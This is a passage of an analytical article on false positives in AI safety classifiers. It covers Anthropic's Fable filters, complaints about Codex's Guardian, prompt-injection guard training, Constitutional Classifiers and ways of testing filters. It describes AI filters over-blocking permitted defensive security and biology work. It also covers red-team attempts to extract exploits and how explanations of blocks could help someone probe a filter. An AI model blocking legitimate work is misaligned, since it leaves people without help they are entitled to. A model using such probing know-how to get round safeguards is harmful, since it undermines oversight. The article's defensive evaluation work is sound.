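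The news coverage then left out the qualifications. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that "medical or biology questions" would have 85% fewer interventions. A virologist who read that would expect fewer interventions but see hardly any change.

### The September update for security work

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Anthropic announced that its newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down in the announcement, Anthropic said Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. The two claims aren't equivalent, because interventions include correct blocks. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated the first claim and Axios the second.

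Part of the reduction comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, a task Fable 5 was supposed to pass to Opus. It is still not allowed to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches customers. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) also remain restricted.

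In June, there was reason for Fable 5's filter to block the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". After such a change, there is reason for Fable 5.1's filter to allow it, even though the filter hasn't become any better at interpreting the request. A hypothetical set of 100 interventions shows how this affects the headline figure.

| Reason for the intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
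| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | 40 | 0 |
| Ordinary coding and debugging | 40 | 20 |
| Exploits and other restricted work | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%, but only half as many wrongful interventions disappear for a programmer who never looks for vulnerabilities. If vulnerability searches had caused 60 of the original 100 interventions, the new policy could account for the entire reduction even if accuracy did not improve. Anthropic wrote only that the policy explains the figure "in part".

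The significance of the 60% cut also depends on the baseline. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If this means the filters in use just before September, it includes the classifier added in July. Suppose that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 125. A 60% cut would bring them down to 50, a 50% cut from the June level. Some of the improvement may therefore only reverse July's increase. The policy has certainly become more permissive. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify vulnerabilities, and Fable 5.1 now does this for anyone who shows it the source code.

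A test in the system card gives cleaner evidence of better accuracy. Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older Opus models and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones, such as repairing known vulnerabilities or responding to a break-in. Every block in this group counts as a false positive, so correct blocks don't affect the result. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. The labelling is the test's weak point, because if the language model mistook a disguised attack for defensive work, the test would count a correct block as an error.

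Anthropic found no sign that protection had weakened. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. Testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, they got one with the help of a weaker model. These tests don't fully settle whether protection weakened, because the new policy permits some material that would previously have counted as a breach.

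The company also had a commercial reason to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes this to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

### Complaints about OpenAI's Codex

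OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had similar trouble with a classifier that looks for signs of hacking. Besides the fallback to a weaker model, users describe Codex hiding the answer altogether and warning them that it has flagged their account for "potentially high-risk cyber activity".

Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* collects complaints about false positives from Codex's public issue tracker. (Guardian is an automatic reviewer in Codex.) The complaints come from people who maintain servers, defend company networks or work on government telecoms software. One reported that the classifier kept interrupting normal maintenance of files on his own computer. Another wrote that it made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. False positives also stopped a third from completing the identity check that exempts security professionals.

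When Fable falls back to another model, the switch affects only that conversation, but an account warning leaves the user wondering whether another harmless request will lead to a suspension. A cautious employee might stop using Codex for security work, even work the filter would have allowed.

The complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Vaughan counts at least ten substantial reports between April and July and links to eight, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many harmless sessions went smoothly. People who had no trouble don't open an issue, and many who did have trouble probably just tried again. Each complaint also relies on the user's own description of the work, and some of the blocks may have been correct under OpenAI's rules.

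On 25 August, Vaughan (2026) described false positives as "a live issue" in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* and listed four further complaints.

### Were the filters matching keywords?

Many of the people affected concluded that the filter was reacting to particular words. Vaughan's table of suspected trigger words includes "token", "authorization", "payload" and "risk". According to him, the Codex classifier responds to which terms occur together, regardless of what the writer intends. For example, he claims, without giving any scores, that a request to fix a check in "my" software scores about the same as a request to bypass that check in "their" software.

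Lists like his are hard to interpret because users remember the sessions that were flagged, not the ones that passed. Suppose Codex handles 10,000 harmless sessions, of which 3,000 contain "token", a word that programmers use for login credentials among other things. The filter wrongly flags 200 sessions, and 120 of those contain the word. Although 2,880 of the 3,000 sessions that contain "token", or 96%, passed, the word appears in 60% of flagged sessions and only 30% of all sessions, which can make it look like the cause. The word may also be common in flagged sessions because people who work on security use it more.

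According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 uses the probe and second classifier described earlier. The probe sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to the second classifier, and neither checks the text against a keyword list.

The users could still be right, because *When Benchmarks Lie* found shortcuts in a classifier that also worked on internal activations. Anthropic trained its cybersecurity classifier on harmful exchanges, supplemented with imitation jailbreaks and attacks from automated testers. If the harmless examples included too little ordinary security work, this classifier could have learned to rely on shortcuts too.

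Still, the more likely explanation for most of the Fable complaints is that the filter recognised a topic. The probe's first task is to detect a whole subject, and the company had decided to block nearly all of biology. Such a filter reacts to "What is protein?" because the question is about biology, and it would probably have reacted to a question about enzymes that never used the word "protein". Scale AI's study of network defenders also supports this explanation, since the meaning of a whole request predicted refusals much better than attack words did.

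A simple experiment could show whether the filter reacts to the word or the topic. A researcher would take a harmless request that the filter blocks and replace the suspected word with a plain description, then put the word into a harmless request on an unrelated subject. A filter that reacts to the word should pass the first request and flag the second, while one that reacts to the topic should do the opposite. Vaughan advises developers to use synonyms for alarming terms but reports no such comparison.

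He also claims that the Codex classifier keeps a risk score that only rises during a session, so harmless commands are treated as suspicious because of earlier ones. Earlier commands may well have this effect, since Loukides had the same experience with Claude, but a rising score isn't needed to explain it. The filter checks a flagged passage again every time the software resends the conversation.

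## Reducing false positives without weakening the filter

Making a filter flag less lowers its false-positive rate, but lowering the rate while still catching the same attacks is harder. A remedy's false-positive rate therefore means little without its recall, yet several published tests report only one of the two.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

If a filter has learned to treat "ignore" as proof of an attack, it needs harmless training examples that contain the word. The difficulty is finding which words need such examples. *InjecGuard*, the paper that introduced NotInject, describes a simple method. The researchers first trained a guard model in the usual way on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. A language model then wrote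 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of the flagged tokens. The researchers added these to the training data and retrained the guard model from scratch.

| Training | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic data and attacks in 17 formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| The same, with the look-alike sentences | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
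| The same, with a general method against shortcuts instead | 13.3% | not given | 65.5% |

The look-alikes removed almost two thirds of the false positives on NotInject and slightly raised recall. The general method removed almost as many, but its recall was about 12 percentage points lower than with the look-alikes. The two methods would have looked nearly equal if recall had not been measured.

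The second row shows how easily a developer can cause the problem. The researchers added a few hundred samples to cover formats that attackers use, such as emails and log files. Recall rose by 6 points, but false positives on NotInject rose by 11.

The method does not slow the filter down, because the new guard model is no larger than the old one and still takes about 15 milliseconds per text. It does require a second full training run. When the researchers instead only continued training the existing model on the new sentences, it still flagged 32% of NotInject.

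The improvement is probably larger on NotInject than it would be elsewhere. The researchers didn't train on NotInject itself, but the same language model wrote the training sentences and NotInject's from the same instructions, with one, two or three suspicious words in each. *PIDS-Bench* later found that training on look-alikes transfers poorly to harmless prompts from other sources. Checking tokens one at a time also can't detect words that count as evidence only in combination, like the triggers that SecAlign's models refused mainly in security documentation. A guard model that flags 14% of ordinary harmless text is still unusable for most services.

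### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take their policy as input along with each text, so an operator can correct a misjudged rule without retraining the model. If a hospital's filter blocks nurses' questions about overdoses, the operator can add an exception that applies from the next request.

OpenAI compared the two safeguard models with the general-purpose models it had built them from. On its 2022 moderation test, both safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the larger general model and 78.7% for the smaller one. On ToxicChat, the smaller safeguard model scored slightly higher than the larger, at 79.9% against 79.3%. An operator may therefore gain little from the more expensive version. F1 scores don't show whether the improvement came from fewer false positives or fewer misses.

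OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform this way. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version, Safety Reasoner, assesses. It sometimes runs the check while the user is receiving the answer, which avoids the delay, but a false positive may then interrupt the user partway through reading.

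The models also write out their reasoning, which could help an operator find the rule behind a wrongful block. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was given. An operator who relies on it may rewrite a rule that didn't cause the block.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses a written policy earlier in the process, to produce training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a "constitution" that lists both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers for every entry, and other programs translate and paraphrase them. The classifiers therefore learn from both harmless and harmful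 chemistry, and the researchers call the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

The first prototype, designed to put recall first, resisted thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then greatly expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. A new pair of classifiers for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

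The 44% and 0.38% false-positive rates are not directly comparable, because the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the improved method and what appears to be the prototype's broader scope, the rate was about 1.74%, which is still a large improvement. In the researchers' test, the new version also let fewer attacks through than the prototype had. The effect on false positives was uneven, with a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry.

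Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They then put a classifier that uses little compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. The last column counts attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

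| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine tenths. But in their table, a rebuilt version of the older design has a rate of 0.073%, so the new design itself may account for a fall of only about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate ones. Its main improvement was using less computing power. *Exstill* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the overhead is roughly 1% of computing power.

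*Exstill* also describes the 0.05% as a share of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused. That includes correct refusals, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system wrongly refused.

The final system did not appear to protect less well than the older design. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the older design's rate. A difference that small could be luck, so the figures are better evidence that recall did not fall than that it improved.

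The probe scores every token as the answer appears, and one high score could stop the whole answer. To prevent single words from triggering false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and an alarming word scores +8, the average is −3.25, still clearly in the harmless range. A run of suspicious tokens raises the average, so the probe can still detect a dangerous passage. The training also penalises confident false alarms most heavily. In tests at the same refusal rate, averaging and this weighting together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

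### A cheap check before an expensive one

In a two-stage filter, the cheap check can flag many harmless requests because a flag only sends the request to a stronger classifier. In Anthropic's version with two classifiers, the cheap one cost a third as much per text as the strong one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Taking the strong classifier's cost as 1, the total per text is

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

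instead of 1. The probe costs almost nothing, since it reuses numbers the main model has already computed, and it passed on only 5.5%.

The second check can also reduce false positives. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The cheap check flags 10% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. The strong classifier flags 1% and 95%. If their errors are independent, the strong classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless requests it receives:

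10% × 1% = 0.1%

The strong classifier then produces 100 false positives instead of the 1,000 it would have produced alone. Recall is 98% × 95%, or about 93%, so the service misses about two more attacks per 100 than it would with the strong classifier alone. The second stage can't recover attacks that the first check lets through, because the strong classifier never receives them.

The assumption of independence is doubtful if both classifiers learned from similar data. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless requests concern computer security, and both classifiers react to security vocabulary. In the table, their overall false-positive rates remain 10% and 1%, but the errors are concentrated in this group.

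| | Security requests (5,000) | Other requests (95,000) | All harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the cheap check | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the strong classifier alone | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by both | 600 | 16 | 616 |

Even if the errors are independent within each group, the combined filter now produces 616 false positives instead of 100. For people who ask about security, the chance of a wrongful block falls only from 15% to 12%. Nearly all other false positives disappear, but the users they affected were seldom wrongly blocked before. In the extreme case, the lightweight check flags every harmless request that the strong classifier wrongly flags, and all 1,000 false positives remain.

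The stages should therefore work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and the external classifier than between those of two external classifiers. This is encouraging, but they measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, and reducing false positives depends on whether the probe and the classifier disagree about harmless text. They also note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

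The strong classifier in the final system can't always correct the probe's mistakes, because the final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. If the threshold is zero, a request that scores +3 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets 0.3 and stays blocked, even when the classifier is right.

Other designs send only uncertain cases to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds. A language model classifies texts that score between them, and a probe decides the rest. The language model runs less often this way, but it never checks a harmless text that the probe scores as a clear attack. Many of the hard benign prompts in *PIDS-Bench* got near-certain attack scores, so mistakes like those could bypass the second stage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tried a narrow and a wide band of uncertainty in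 a similar filter. The wider band changed F1 by no more than a few thousandths on four of the five datasets, possibly because most of the remaining errors were confident ones.

### Comparing two explanations of a text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that hides words and estimates how well "safe" and "unsafe" each explain them, flagged none of the 339 NotInject sentences. Lek and colleagues don't publish its recall, and they didn't test it on prompt injections. Its F1 on harmful content does allow a lower limit. Precision can't exceed 100%, so

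recall ≥ F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

LLaDA-Guard's F1 on ToxicChat was 77.6%, which means it caught at least 63% of the harmful prompts. On XSTest its F1 was 88.8%, which means it caught at least 80%. It therefore didn't get zero false positives by flagging almost nothing, but these results don't show whether it would catch an injection.

LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1 over six test sets, at 84.9%, just ahead of WildGuard's 84.8%. WildGuard wrongly flagged almost twice as many of the harmless PHTest prompts, so LLaDA-Guard produced fewer false positives with no obvious loss on the six sets. Qwen3Guard had higher average precision over all thresholds, 94.1% against LLaDA-Guard's 92.7%, so LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes partly from scores that suit the default threshold.

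Output filters are also prone to flagging a safe answer because the question was unsafe. To test for this, the researchers attached the same safe answer to a safe question and to an unsafe one in each of 250 trials, and asked each guard model to judge only the answer. A good filter should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe question, Qwen3Guard flagged the answer 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard hardly changed, because they use separate instructions for judging questions and answers. Separating the instructions takes much less work than developing a new kind of model.

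LLaDA-Guard needs more computation than an ordinary guard model, which usually processes the text once to produce a verdict. It makes six estimates, three for each of the two labels, and its developers acknowledge that this can be expensive on a busy service. The tests cover only English.

### After the filter has flagged something

A service can also make each false positive less harmful, for instance with a fallback, but a rational operator may then flag more people. In the earlier example, the strict setting was worthwhile if a miss did more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive. If a fallback halves the harm of each false positive, the strict setting becomes worthwhile for misses half as serious. Fable 5's launch fits this pattern. Anthropic says that the broad biology filter let it release the model weeks or months before a more precise filter would have been ready.

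Users can correct the problem more easily if they are told why the filter blocked something, particularly if they are shown the passage as well as the category. LLaDA-Guard can find the words responsible by hiding each one in turn and measuring how far the score falls. A user could then see that one line of a log file caused the block. The same information would also help someone probe the filter, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge. A service could reduce that risk by naming only the file or web page, which would still have saved Tom's operator most of twelve hours.

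Lek and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite flagged prompts until another guard model accepted them. The model changed "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is harmless, but it is no longer the user's question. An operator who uses this method should at least show the user the new wording before answering it.

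Letting users appeal a block works best when the block applies to an account or will recur, since a person with an urgent question will rarely wait for a reviewer. Reviewing appeals takes less time than one might expect from the number of false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 10,000 requests and users appeal 2% of them, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each appeal needs ten hours. A stronger model could handle the easy cases, provided it doesn't rely on the same shortcut as the filter.

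Successful appeals also give the developer harmless examples from real use, which most look-alike training lacks. These examples shouldn't go straight into the training data, because an attacker can appeal too, and many honest users won't bother to appeal.

### Verified access for professionals

Judging a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" requires information about who is asking, however well a filter interprets the wording. Verified access supplies some of that information. Besides the identity checks for security work, Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

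Operators can use the lenient setting for verified users if verification keeps most attackers out. In the earlier example, 100 in a million requests were harmful, and the strict setting prevented nine misses but added about 9,000 false positives. If only ten in a million requests from verified users are harmful, the strict setting prevents about one miss and adds the same number of false positives. The lenient setting is then better unless a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. But an attacker who forges credentials or steals a verified account is probably more capable than average, so each remaining miss may do more harm.

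Exemption procedures burden honest applicants. In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. Claude Code found one and helped fix it before the safeguards stopped the work. He objects that applying for an exemption takes several business days, requires an identity card or passport, and ends any arrangement that keeps his data from being stored. Even then, approval isn't guaranteed. He finished the work with openly available models, including GLM 5.3.

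This is one angry account, and the engineer gives no details of the blocked requests, but the objections are still reasonable. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a running service can't sensibly wait days to fix it. A company that has promised its own customers confidentiality may be unable to accept verification because it would lose its storage exemption, even if its engineers are willing to show their passports. And if the filter drives a defender to an unguarded model, it hasn't prevented anything, and the provider can no longer see the work.

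The engineer also argues that criminals use models without safeguards. This is a good argument if those models are equally capable, but a weaker one if the restricted model can do things that others can't, as Anthropic claims Fable 5 can in biology.

A provider could avoid some of the burden by verifying a company once instead of every employee, deciding applications before an emergency arises, and deleting the identity document after checking it. The storage requirement is harder to remove, because the provider presumably wants records in case a verified user turns out to be an attacker. Students and hobbyists without an employer to vouch for them would still have difficulty getting verified, so verified access can't replace a more accurate filter.

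### A test procedure

A team that runs a filter can find its main sources of false positives without access to the filter's internals. The first step is to write pairs of harmless prompts that differ in one surface feature. One version might say "kill the process" and the other "stop the process". Other pairs could put the same question in plain text and in JSON, or before and after a pasted document. Suppose a team tests 500 pairs for one trigger word and gets these results:

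| | Version without the word: flagged | Version without the word: passes |
|---|---|---|
| Version with the word: flagged | 5 | 33 |
| Version with the word: passes | 2 | 460 |

In 35 pairs, the filter flags only one version. It flags 33 of these only with the word and 2 only without it. If the word made no difference, the split would be about even. A split of 33 to 2 is practically impossible by chance, so the word is responsible for most of these flags. The five pairs flagged in both versions must have another cause. Testing unrelated technical words in its place would rule out an effect of unusual wording in general.

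The pairs show what the filter reacts to, but not how often users write such things. To measure that, the team needs to run the filter on real traffic, which it can do in the background without blocking any requests, as Anthropic did for a month with its newer classifiers. If harmful requests are rare, people only have to read the flagged ones. Suppose the filter flags 300 of 200,000 requests and reviewers, who don't see the scores, judge 240 of those 300 harmless. The false-positive rate is then about 0.12%, because nearly all the 200,000 requests are harmless. The team needs permission to read customers' text, and the sample will leave out customers with strict privacy agreements.

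Zhang and Ren's study of self-harm detectors showed that test sets can't replace this step. The team should also keep some sources of harmless text out of training entirely, so that it can tell whether an improvement extends beyond the examples it added.

Next, the team should break the false positive rate down by topic, language, file format and conversation length, and set a limit for each group as well as for the whole. Sharma and colleagues used similar limits to choose thresholds, looking for the highest recall that kept added false positives at or below 0.5% on ordinary multi-turn conversations, 5% on single questions and 5% on a set of hard benign prompts. Small groups give less certain estimates. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless chemistry questions, its true false positive rate on such questions could still be about 1%.

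The team has to measure recall again after every change, including changes to the training data, the policy, the threshold and the software that extracts text. The fairest way to compare the old and new versions is to set both to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic, then count the attacks each one catches. Totals can hide a new weakness. Both versions might catch 900 of 1,000 test attacks, but the new one might miss 40 attacks in log files that the old one caught, and catch 40 others that the old one missed. The team should therefore list each attack that the old version caught and the new one misses.

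The harmful test set needs attacks written in plain, polite language as well as attacks full of trigger words. Otherwise, a filter that has only learned to disregard the word "ignore" may look as safe as one that responds to the meaning of the whole sentence. The team also needs new attacks from people who haven't seen the training data. In Anthropic's paid testing programme, nobody found a single method that got the first two-stage system to answer all the test questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.
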